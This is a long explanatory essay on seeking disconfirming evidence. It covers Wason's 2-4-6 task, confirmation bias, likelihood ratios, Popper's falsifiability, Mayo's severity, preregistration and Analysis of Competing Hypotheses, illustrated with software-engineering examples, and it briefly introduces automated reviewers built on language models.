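# Seeking disconfirming evidence, and building the search into automated reviewers

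## What looking for disconfirming evidence means

Disconfirming evidence is an observation that is less likely if a claim is true than if it is false. The textbook example is a black swan, which cannot exist if all swans are white. Most disconfirming evidence is weaker, and finding it usually takes a deliberate search. Scientists, intelligence analysts, military planners and others have developed procedures for this search. Engineers are now trying to build the same procedures into software that reviews code, mathematical proofs and research papers.

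### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. Each student had to find the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice. After every set, Wason said whether it fitted. Students who felt highly confident could announce a rule. If it was wrong, he said so and the session continued until the student got it right, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

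One first-year student, aged 19, began with 1 3 5, on the theory that each number is two more than the last. That set fitted Wason's rule, as did 16 18 20 and 99 101 103, and she announced that the rule was adding two, remarking that the numbers could hardly have any other connection. She was wrong. She tried 1 5 9, noticed that the middle number was the average of the outer two, and announced that as the rule, which was also wrong. After 6 10 14, 7 11 15 and 2 25 48 all fitted, she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. This restated the rule Wason had just rejected. She tried four more sets and gave up when the 45 minutes ran out.

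Her last two sets were 12 9 8 and 77 75 71. Both decrease, so the answer to each was no, as her own rule predicted, even though the unequal steps make them look like attempts to break the pattern. In eleven sets she never tried an increasing one with unequal steps, such as 1 4 9, which would have got a yes and disproved every rule she announced.

A third-year student, aged 25, started in much the same way, with 12 24 36 and 8 10 12. Then she changed the size of the step to try 2 6 10, which fitted, so the numbers did not have to go up by two. She reversed the original set to 6 4 2, which did not fit, so the order mattered. Even numbers with irregular gaps (2 6 8, then 8 54 98) fitted. So did 1 17 23, which showed that the numbers did not have to be even. She tried two more increasing sets and, after nine minutes in total, gave her answer as "ascending numbers".

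Six of the 29 were right at their first announcement, ten more were right at their second, and 21 in total eventually found the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts in a study that gives language models the same kind of puzzle.

Wason also measured how the students had tested their ideas. He compared each reason a student wrote down with the set beside it and all later sets, and counted the sets that contradicted the reason (incompatible) and those that agreed with it (compatible). The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time. It averaged 0.24, or roughly one incompatible set for every four compatible ones, among the 22 who first announced a wrong rule. (One student never announced a rule.) Fifteen of those 22 had tried no incompatible sets before they announced.

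The six successful students may simply have been more patient, since they tested 8.0 sets on average before announcing, against 3.7 for the others. A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, gave 180 people the puzzle with three announcements each. Of the people who had no training, 37 percent found the rule. Of those who practised listing the properties of the starting numbers and using them to make new sets, 38 percent found it. Of those who practised listing each property, naming its opposite and building a set from the opposite, 78 percent found it. The people trained in opposites tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained people did, so their gain came from the kind of set they tried.

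### Confirmation bias, and two kinds of test

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, or give too much weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. Wason's 1960 paper does not contain the phrase, although *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) credits him with coining it. The idea dates back at least to 1620, when Francis Bacon wrote that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it".

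Nickerson's long review of the research, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), reserves the term mainly for selecting evidence without noticing. A defence lawyer who presents only one side does so on purpose, and everyone in court knows it. The students in Wason's study were not arguing for a side and had nothing to gain from "adding two" being the answer. This makes their behaviour odd, and it is also why telling people to be impartial may not help much.

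The number task is about seeking evidence. The other half of the definition is giving evidence too much weight, which Born illustrates with an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored the social behaviour of pigs in two videos. The researchers told them that one video showed an especially sociable breeding line and the other showed ordinary pigs. Both videos were the same footage, mirrored and slightly altered in brightness. The students recorded more friendly contact and less aggression when they believed they were watching the sociable line, although nobody had offered them a reward for doing so.

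Whether Wason's students were biased is open to dispute. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes what the students did in more neutral terms. A positive test checks a case that should fit the current hypothesis, and a negative test checks one that should not. (Some papers, following Wason, say "compatible" and "incompatible".) If the hypothesis is "increasing by two", then 6 8 10 is a positive test and 2 4 7 is a negative one. Every set that increases by two also increases, so in Wason's puzzle a positive test of this hypothesis always gets a yes, and only a negative test can expose the mistake. But Wason designed the puzzle to have that property, and when a hypothesis is too broad, positive tests are the ones that can refute it.

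The distinction is also harder to draw than it looks. Each of the successful student's nine sets fitted the reason she wrote next to it, so by her own account she ran only positive tests. But she kept changing the hypothesis. The set 2 6 10 was a positive test of "even numbers increasing by four" and also a negative test of "increasing by two", which she had just been considering. Nickerson reports a similar objection from N. E. Wetherick, who pointed out in 1962 that you cannot tell from a set of numbers whether the person chose it to support an idea or to rule one out. So it seems that having a second idea helped her, and wanting to disprove the first may have had little to do with her success. The training in opposites fits this reading, since it gives people alternatives without requiring them to doubt anything.

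### How much an observation counts

Knowing that a test is positive or negative does not settle how far its result should change anyone's mind. For that one needs the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim H and an observation D, it is

P(D | H) / P(D | not H).

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 is disconfirming evidence, as defined at the start of this section. A ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence either way.

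Bayes' theorem is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In the version given in Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule*, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33.

Suppose a programmer is 70 percent sure that a change to a program has fixed an occasional crash. She uses the program for a day and it doesn't crash. If the change worked, the chance of a day without a crash is 0.9, because some other fault could still crash the program. If it didn't work, the chance is 0.8, because the crash was already rare. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the odds that the change worked rise from 2.33 to about 2.63, and her confidence rises from 70 to 72 percent.

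Suppose she instead runs a stress test that recreates the conditions under which the program used to fail. A cured program passes with probability 0.9, as before, but an uncured one passes with probability only 0.2. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises her probability that the program is cured to 0.91. A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and lowers it to 0.23.

| What she observes | Probability if cured | Probability if not cured | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
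|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.72 |
| A crash during the day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Stress test passed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Stress test failed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.23 |

The quiet day and the passed test have the same probability in the first column, so someone who asks only "Is this what I would expect if I were right?" will treat them as equally good evidence. Nickerson collects evidence that people often consider how well an observation fits their hypothesis but not how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false, a tendency known as pseudodiagnosticity.

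The stronger test also risks lowering the programmer's confidence. Before running it, she should expect a pass with probability 0.69 and a failure with probability 0.31. If she averages the confidence she would have after each result, weighted by those probabilities, she gets 0.70, which is where she started. This holds for any test. Nobody can design an observation that should be expected to raise their confidence on average, and a result can raise it a lot only if the opposite result would have lowered it.

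The same arithmetic explains what went wrong for the student who gave up. A set such as 16 18 20 gets a yes with probability 1 under both her rule, "increasing by two", and the true rule, "increasing", so the ratio between them is 1. Her first three sets all had that ratio, so their combined ratio was also 1. She became sure of her rule on evidence that fit the true rule equally well. Testing 2 4 7 would have ruled out her rule, because a yes has probability 0 under "increasing by two" and probability 1 under "increasing".

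In real cases, the probability of the observation if the claim is false is usually hard to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways and each would give the observation a different probability. The programmer's 0.8 and 0.2 are guesses about how a program that still had the bug would behave. A rough guess is still better than leaving the probability out.

### The procedure in five steps

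The traditions of looking for disconfirming evidence developed for different purposes and have different terms, but most of their methods fit one procedure.

1. State the claim. "The change cured the crash" is too loose to test until someone says which crash, on which machines.
2. Say what would count against it, preferably before looking, while there is no result to explain away.
3. Look where such evidence would turn up. For the programmer that means the stress test, since a day of ordinary use would probably be quiet either way.
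4. Check whatever turns up. A crash in the stress test may come from a different fault, or from a mistake in the test.
5. Revise the claim, or record the search that found nothing. An empty search supports a claim only as far as it would have found a fault had there been one, so the record has to say where one looked.

The student who gave up stated her claims clearly enough, but she left out the second step and never named, in her written reasons, a set that would prove her wrong. The fourth step was unnecessary in Wason's puzzle because the experimenter's answers were always correct, which is a large simplification. Wason observed that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and outside the laboratory a good deal of apparent counter-evidence is itself mistaken.

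Six traditions each concentrate on one part of this procedure. Scientific falsification, which the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, concentrates on stating the claim, since a claim too vague to fail cannot be tested. Devil's advocacy appoints a person to say what would count against a plan when everyone else favours it. Red teaming looks where the failures are by having people attack a plan or system as an adversary would. Founders of new companies use customer interviews to look for evidence in what people have already done and paid for, because opinions about a new product may only be polite. Structured intelligence analysis concentrates on checking the evidence found, by setting each piece against several explanations to see whether it favours any of them. The Socratic method concentrates on revision. The questioner draws out the claimant's other beliefs until they conflict with the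 claim, and the claimant then has to revise either the claim or one of those beliefs.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to the text it is given. An automated reviewer is a language model, or a system of several, that judges whether a piece of work is sound and gives its reasons. It can pass faulty work (a false acceptance) or find fault with sound work (a false rejection).

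## Stating a claim so that it can fail, and choosing the test

No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan proves the claim false. Popper built his account of science on this logical asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A theory is false if a prediction it implies fails, but it may still be false if the prediction succeeds, because false theories also imply true predictions. In Wason's puzzle, the false rule "increasing by two" correctly implied that 16 18 20 would fit.

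Popper concluded that a scientific claim must be refutable but need not be provable. He counted "It will rain here tomorrow" as an empirical statement because a dry day would refute it. He did not count "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" because it fits any weather. He made this exact in a later chapter, *Falsifiability*, where he called a theory falsifiable if it contradicts at least one conceivable report of a particular event at a particular place and time. He called the reports a theory contradicts its potential falsifiers. A theory with more potential falsifiers forbids more and so contains more information.

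Popper traced the idea to Vienna in 1919. His lecture *Science* (1957) describes how he told the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, about a child's case that did not seem to fit this theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that any behaviour would fit. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

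Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount, which astronomers could measure during that year's eclipse. Finding no bending would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper added in a footnote that older physics could account for about half the effect if light consists of particles. Einstein's forecast was therefore a good test because it specified the amount of bending, whereas a forecast of "some bending" would not have distinguished the two theories.

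### Making a vague claim forbid something

Suppose an engineer adds an index (a kind of lookup table) to an online shop's database and reports that "the index made search faster". Almost any result is compatible with this claim. If the average search takes longer afterwards, she can say that she meant the slowest searches, or that search would have been even slower without the index.

For the claim to be able to fail, she has to decide what she will measure, where, over what period, and which figure would count as failure. She could write, "In the week after the change, the median search on the live site will take less than 200 milliseconds." A median of 200 or more would show that the claim is false. The median in the week before was 340. Claiming "less than 340" would rule out fewer results, and the median might have fallen below 340 that week even without the change.

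Making a claim more precise can make it false when the original was true. With a median of 260, the precise claim is false even though search did get faster, which is all she originally said. A reviewer who sharpens someone else's claim before testing it should therefore check that the author accepts the sharper version. Otherwise, the review may refute something nobody asserted.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One crash proves that a program has a bug, but no number of runs without a crash can refute it. Reviewers' objections often take this form. For example, no finite search could refute "This function probably fails on some inputs". A reviewer who instead writes "This function returns a negative price when the basket is empty" has made a claim that anyone could refute by running the function on an empty basket.

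### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose the median does come out at 260. The engineer derived her prediction from the claim about the index, but she also assumed that the database would use the index, that traffic would be ordinary and that the timer was accurate. If a claim H and assumptions A₁, A₂ and A₃ together imply a prediction that fails, it follows only that at least one of the four is false. She can therefore keep H by rejecting one of the assumptions.

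The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this objection about physics in 1906. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem, and it is the main objection to falsification as a method.

Sometimes it is right to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he proposed the same kind of explanation for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the proposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. This time Newton's theory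 was wrong, and Einstein's accounted for the anomaly in 1915.

Popper accepted the logical point and answered it with rules for how scientists should act. *Falsifiability* lists four ways of saving a theory from any result: inventing an assumption for the purpose, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist who derived the prediction. Popper proposed that scientists accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. Under that rule, the engineer can blame a week of heavy traffic for the slow searches only if she draws from it a prediction that could also turn out false, such as that the median for the quiet hours of the night will be below 200.

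A single counterexample does not always refute a universal claim. Popper allowed scientists to attribute a single unrepeatable measurement to error. He also held that a few stray observations do not refute a theory, and that scientists should wait for an effect others can reproduce. So a black swan refutes "all swans are white" only once people have checked that it was a swan and that it was black, and have accepted the observation.

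The rule can be hard to apply, even for its author. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the hypothesis that objects shrink in their direction of motion, which physicists introduced to explain why an experiment failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether. He wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. In a footnote to a later edition, he conceded that it did, but maintained that it was less testable than relativity.

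The rule stops people from protecting a claim with an assumption that can't be tested, but it does not identify which assumption is wrong. The proposed planets Neptune and Vulcan both satisfied it, because each gave astronomers a place to look.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, replied around 1970 that we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters refuse to give up its hard core but may change the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate existing results. This explains why physicists were reasonable to keep Newton's theory for so long despite its failure to account fully for Mercury's orbit, since it kept succeeding elsewhere. But Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover,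 so his standard gives no point at which anyone has to abandon one, which makes it more useful to historians than to a reviewer who has to decide the same day.

The reviewer can also check the assumptions separately, which is more direct. Suppose the engineer is 70 percent sure of her claim and, independently, 95 percent sure that all her assumptions hold. For simplicity, suppose also that the prediction is certain to succeed if everything is true, and equally likely to fail whether the claim, the assumptions or both are false. The probability that something is false is 1 − (0.7 × 0.95) = 0.335. After a failure, the probability that the claim is still true is (0.7 × 0.05)/0.335, or about 0.10. If she had been only 70 percent sure of the assumptions, it would be (0.7 × 0.3)/0.51, or about 0.41. Testing the timer beforehand and confirming that the database uses the index are therefore part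 of the test, because without these checks a failure is much weaker evidence against the claim.

### Excluding rivals one experiment at a time

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, thought that some sciences moved much faster than others because their researchers tested several hypotheses against each other. He recommended that scientists devise alternative hypotheses, then design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude, as nearly as possible, at least one of them. They should carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result, divide what remains into finer hypotheses, and start again.

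One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternated between two kinds or were all equivalent. As Platt tells it, alternating bonds would allow five compounds with two groups added to the ring, and equivalent bonds would allow three. Chemists found three, decades before X-rays could confirm the structure. He describes Louis Pasteur's work on spontaneous generation in the same way. S-shaped necks would keep bacteria out of the flasks if they were falling in, and a cotton plug would stop them if a partial vacuum was sucking them in.

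Klayman and Ha describe a laboratory task that shows where the speed comes from. Each figure is an X or a T, large or small, black or white, and on the left or the right. One of these eight features makes a figure correct. If a small black X on the left is correct, that rules out "large", "white", "T" and "right". If a large black X on the right is also correct, only "black" and "X" are left, and one more figure can decide between them. Three well-chosen tests can therefore identify the correct feature out of eight, but people more often keep one guess until it fails, which takes less effort and memory.

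The engineer could apply this method to her 260 milliseconds. The delay may come from the database or from somewhere outside it, such as the network. Timing the database alone would rule out one or the other, and she could then divide the remaining possibilities the same way.

Duhem's objection still applies to this method. He denied that any experiment could be crucial in Platt's sense, partly because the true explanation may not be on the list. August Kekulé, who had proposed the alternating bonds in benzene, also rescued his hypothesis by suggesting in 1872 that the bonds constantly change places, which would explain why chemists found no more compounds. The experiment had excluded only bonds that stay in place.

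Platt's evidence that the method speeds up science is weak. He picked successes from molecular biology and high-energy physics and attributed them to a habit of mind, without looking for laboratories that had the same habit and made no progress. Critics have since complained that he idealised the fields he admired. He also relied on a psychological argument from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who compared a scientist's affection for a single theory to a parent's for a child and recommended dividing that affection among several theories.

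Some experimental evidence supports considering more than one hypothesis at a time. In a 1980 study that Klayman and Ha describe, Ryan Tweney and colleagues gave people Wason's puzzle but told them that every set of numbers was either "DAX", meaning it fit the original rule, or "MED", meaning it didn't. People now treated the puzzle as having two rules to find, and they did much better. Yet they used even fewer negative tests than usual, because a set such as 2 4 7, which someone might have proposed as a negative test of "increasing by two", was now a positive test of their guess about MED.

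### When only one kind of test can refute a claim

Negative tests were the ones to run in Wason's puzzle because "increasing by two" was too narrow. Klayman and Ha also work through the other ways in which a hypothesis can be wrong, using a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise his products. The table takes his hypothesis to be that television works and nothing else does. (The radio case is an addition to their examples.)

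| What really works | The hypothesis is | Positive test: television | Negative test: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual medium | Too narrow | Always works, so cannot refute it | A magazine advertisement works and refutes it |
| Television at prime time only | Too broad | A daytime commercial fails and refutes it | Never works, so cannot refute it |
| Humour, in any medium | Overlapping the truth | A serious commercial fails and refutes it | A funny radio spot works and refutes it |
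| Radio only | Entirely wrong | Every commercial fails and refutes it | A radio spot works and refutes it |
| Television only | Right | Always works | Never works |

The manufacturer does not know which row he is in, but he can still make a reasoned choice if he has some idea of how common the thing he is looking for is. Let t be the share of cases that really have the property and h the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. Klayman and Ha's formula comes to

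z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h.

If the hypothesis covers as many cases as have the property, so that h and t are equal, this reduces to z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. The positive test is then more likely than the negative test to find a refutation whenever fewer than half the cases have the property.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 files in a large program contain a security hole. A reviewer's rule of thumb marks 100 files as dangerous and is right about 50 of them. Opening a marked file exposes a mistake in the rule half the time, while opening an unmarked file exposes one 50 times in 9,900, or once in 198. A marked file is therefore 99 times as likely to expose a mistake, which matches the formula.

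However, checking the marked files can reveal false rejections but not the 50 dangerous files that the rule passed. Klayman and Ha point out that the choice of test may therefore depend on which error is worse. An employer who worries most about hiring an incompetent person should check the people who were judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so doctors should re-examine people who tested negative.

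Missed cases are also easier to find by starting with known examples of the property and checking whether the hypothesis identifies them. In a collection of files already known to contain holes, the rule will have failed to mark about half, so each file has an even chance of exposing a false acceptance, compared with one in 198. This holds only if the known holes resemble the unknown ones, and they may not, since people tend to find the easy ones first.

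The advice "always try to disconfirm" can mean two things. One is to choose the test most likely to prove the claim wrong, which is usually sensible. The other is to test cases that the hypothesis excludes. That is good advice in Wason's puzzle, but poor advice when the thing one is looking for is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as there really are. Even the first version has an exception when results are uncertain. If a hypothesis is a long shot whose predictions mostly fail, a success is more informative than one more failure.

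### How hard the claim was to pass

Passing a test is weak evidence for a claim if the claim would probably have passed even if it were false. Popper called a test severe when a false theory would probably fail it, but he never worked out how to measure severity. The philosopher Deborah Mayo measures it using the error rates of ordinary statistical tests. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a claim only if they agree with it and there was a high probability that they would have agreed with it less well had it been false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed. It is a measure of how well the test has probed the claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

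Mayo's *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) works through an example in which the water leaving a plant should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Staff take 100 readings at random times and get a mean of 152. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10, so the mean of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1.

Take the claim that the true average is above 151. If this is false, the average is 151 or lower, and the hardest case to rule out is exactly 151. The observed mean is one standard deviation above that. A normally distributed quantity falls below that point with probability 0.84, so if the average were 151, the staff would have got a lower mean 84 percent of the time. The severity is 0.84. In general, for the claim that the average is above c,

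severity = Φ((152 − c)/1),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

| Claim about the average | Distance of 152 from the boundary | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 2 standard deviations | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | −1 | 0.16 |

The same 100 readings are good evidence that the water is too hot but very poor evidence that it is three degrees too hot. Reporting only that the result was "significant" leaves out this difference.

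The calculation also shows that a test that finds nothing can rule out a large problem without ruling out a small one. If the mean had been 151, the usual test would not have rejected the claim that the water averages 150 or less. But the severity of that claim would be only 0.16, because a plant running slightly over 150 would quite often produce a mean that low. The claim "152 or less" would have a severity of 0.84.

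These figures assume that the readings are independent. If readings taken close together tend to be similar, so that 100 of them carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the standard deviation of the mean is 2 and the severity of "above 151" drops from 0.84 to 0.69. This is another instance of Duhem's problem, and Mayo agrees that the assumptions need separate checks.

### The Bayesian alternative

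A Bayesian instead asks how probable it is, given the water readings, that the average is above 151. With a flat prior, which favors no possible average over another, the answer is 0.84. A reader of *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* pointed out that the two methods give the same numbers throughout the example. The reply was that the number still means something different in each method.

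The numbers also differ with other priors. Suppose past records suggest that the average is usually close to 150, and we represent that expectation as a normal distribution centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 1. Combining it with the readings gives a distribution centred on 151, so the probability that the average is above 151 is 0.50. The severity is still 0.84, because it depends only on the test. The records are surely relevant to someone deciding whether to shut the plant, but not to someone judging whether the readings were a good test.

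The deeper disagreement is about how the data were collected. Suppose the staff had kept taking readings until the mean was two standard deviations above 150, and then stopped. With enough readings, they will get there even when the true average is exactly 150. Mayo counts this heavily against the result. But the likelihood ratio between two specific averages is the same as if they had planned that number of readings from the start. Van Dongen and Sprenger (2023), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that severity matters to a Bayesian at an earlier stage, because a hypothesis with specific, risky predictions makes a test more informative on average. Mayo replies that, on this account, the evidence still looks equally strong after a lax test and a strict one.

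She also objects to comparing a claim with a single weak rival. Seeing one white swan is infinitely more probable if 90 percent of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it does not establish that 90 percent are white. The likelihood ratio as the previous section defined it avoids this problem because its denominator covers every way the claim could be false. If all other proportions of white swans are equally likely, the chance of seeing a white one if the claim is false is about 0.5, and the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is weak evidence. However, calculating this ratio requires someone to judge how likely the alternatives are.

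Finding out what the researchers did matters more to a reviewer than choosing between the two schools. If they measure 20 independent outcomes and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A Bayesian who knows about the other 19 can include them in the calculation. If the researchers report only the one that passed, neither method can correct for the rest.

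### Writing down the failure condition first

Preregistration deals with this by having researchers publish their hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis before they see the data. The engineer would record "median below 200 milliseconds, live site, first week" before switching the index on. If she later reports the slowest searches instead, anyone can see that she changed the measure.

Whether preregistration makes a test more severe depends on what "severe" means. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that readers can assess severity in Popper's sense from the hypothesis and the evidence alone, without knowing when anyone wrote them down. Severity in Mayo's sense does depend on how the researchers arrived at the result, but the paper argues that preregistration does not help there either if researchers may depart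 from the plan. That seems too strong for departures they disclose, since a reader can at least ask what prompted them. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat the existence of a plan as proof that someone followed it.

In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for a practical effect of registering a trial's main outcome in advance, which researchers began to do around 2000. They examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Large public trials suit this comparison because they are harder to leave unpublished than small ones when the result is disappointing.

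Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Under the earlier practice, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main result. But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and could not assign trials to register or not. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those years, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, so registration probably explains only part of the drop from 57 to 8 percent.

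## Weighing the same evidence against several explanations

Intelligence analysts usually can't decide in advance what evidence to collect, as researchers running a trial can. They have to work with the reports that come in, and most of those fit more than one explanation. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of army analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would attack along. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three favoured one of the two most likely routes, three favoured the other and nine were neutral. The analysts' confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked at first, although the new evidence was evenly balanced.

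Structured analytic techniques, such as devil's advocacy and red teaming, are written procedures meant to protect analysts from this kind of mistake. They were mostly optional in the United States until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which reviewers attributed partly to intelligence failures. A 2004 act of Congress then required agencies to use such techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them.

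One of the best-known methods for this is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set out in a chapter of the same name in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, find that the evidence fits it, and stop there, without noticing that the same evidence would also fit other answers.

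### The eight steps

Suppose the online shop's website goes down one Friday evening and the engineer has to find out why. In step 1 she lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently from her. They come up with a bug in that afternoon's software update, a failed disk, and an attack that flooded the site with traffic. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation at this stage just because no evidence supports it yet. His example is deception by an opponent, which leaves little evidence if the opponent does it well.

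In step 2, she lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything missing. For each explanation, she asks what she would expect to see if it were true. An attack, for instance, should have produced a jump in traffic.

In step 3 she draws a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She fills it in one row at a time, marking whether each item is consistent (+), inconsistent (−) or strongly inconsistent (−−) with each explanation.

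| Evidence | Faulty update | Failed disk | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stopped responding at 6 p.m. | + | + | + |
| The update had passed its automatic tests | − | + | + |
| The update had already run for three hours without trouble | − | + | + |
| The disk's self-check shows no errors | + | −− | + |
| Traffic before the failure was normal | + | + | −− |
| Nobody has claimed an attack or demanded money | + | + | − |

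Working along the rows is the main difference from ordinary practice, in which an analyst looks for everything that fits one explanation. It shows which items are diagnostic, meaning they help tell the explanations apart. Heuer compares a non-diagnostic item to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The temperature's likelihood ratio between the illnesses is close to 1.

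Step 4 is to refine the matrix. The engineer deletes the first row, which fits every explanation, and keeps a note of it elsewhere. She also considers whether to add, merge or reword any explanations.

In step 5 she works down the columns and tries to reject explanations. Heuer's rule is that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and that pluses matter far less. The failed disk has one minus and the other two explanations have two each, so the failed disk ranks first.

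In step 6 she asks how this ranking would change if the few items that drive it were wrong. If the self-check last ran on Monday, a clean result is no evidence about Friday, and she has no evidence left against the disk. In step 7 she reports how likely all three explanations are, including the ones she doubts. In step 8 she names future observations that would show she was wrong. For example, if a second server crashes after receiving the same update, she should look at the update again.

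### Where the scoring misleads

The engineer's ranking is probably wrong. Faulty updates often pass their tests, since those that fail are rarely released, and many bugs take a few hours to cause trouble, so neither minus in the first column should count for much. A clean self-check from a disk that has just failed would be much more surprising.

To see how much this matters, she can give each mark a relative likelihood, which is the item's probability under that explanation divided by its probability under the explanations it fits. A plus gets 1, and in this example each single minus gets 0.8 and each double minus gets 0.05. If the items are independent of each other under each explanation, she can multiply the numbers in each column.

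| Method | Faulty update | Failed disk | Attack | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 2 | Failed disk |
| Score − as −1 and −− as −2, and add | −2 | −2 | −3 | Tie between update and disk |
| Multiply the relative likelihoods | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Faulty update |

If she initially thought the update and the disk equally likely, she should now think the update 12.8 times as likely as the disk. The second row of the table shows how analysts score the matrix in a later version of ACH, which produces only a tie. Adding scores would give the same order as multiplying likelihoods if the scores were proportional to the logarithms of the likelihoods. On that scale, a double minus here should count about 13 times as much as a single minus, but the later version counts it only twice as much.

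Heuer called the result of counting "only a rough ranking", told analysts to override a matrix they disagreed with, and suggested writing a probability in each cell where that would help. The UK Ministry of Defence comes closer to using probabilities. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that under the ministry's handbook, analysts score each item from 0 to 4 for how likely it would be if the explanation were true. They then add the scores, so an explanation that makes one item almost impossible loses only four points, which a few ordinary items can offset.

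Mandel and colleagues object to leaving out the supporting evidence. Under the later version's rule, analysts total only the negative scores, so an explanation that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items loses to a rival that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Heuer discounted support because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any explanation. That is a good reason to ignore items that fit all the explanations, but the analyst has already deleted those in step 4. The remaining items do discriminate between explanations, so ignoring the support they provide is hard to justify.

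Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying Popper, whose argument was about universal claims. Most intelligence questions are about particular events, such as whether a country is building a weapon, and a single report rarely settles them.

Scores also depend on where an analyst draws the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against one explanation and that three items count somewhat more heavily against another. All three analysts score the first explanation −5. They may score the second −6, −5 or −3, depending on whether they rate three, two or none of its items −2, so they end up with three different rankings although they agree about the evidence.

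Finally, none of ACH's eight steps covers how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in. Heuer let analysts list background knowledge as evidence, so the engineer could add a row saying that most of the shop's past failures followed an update, but she would have to remember to do so herself.

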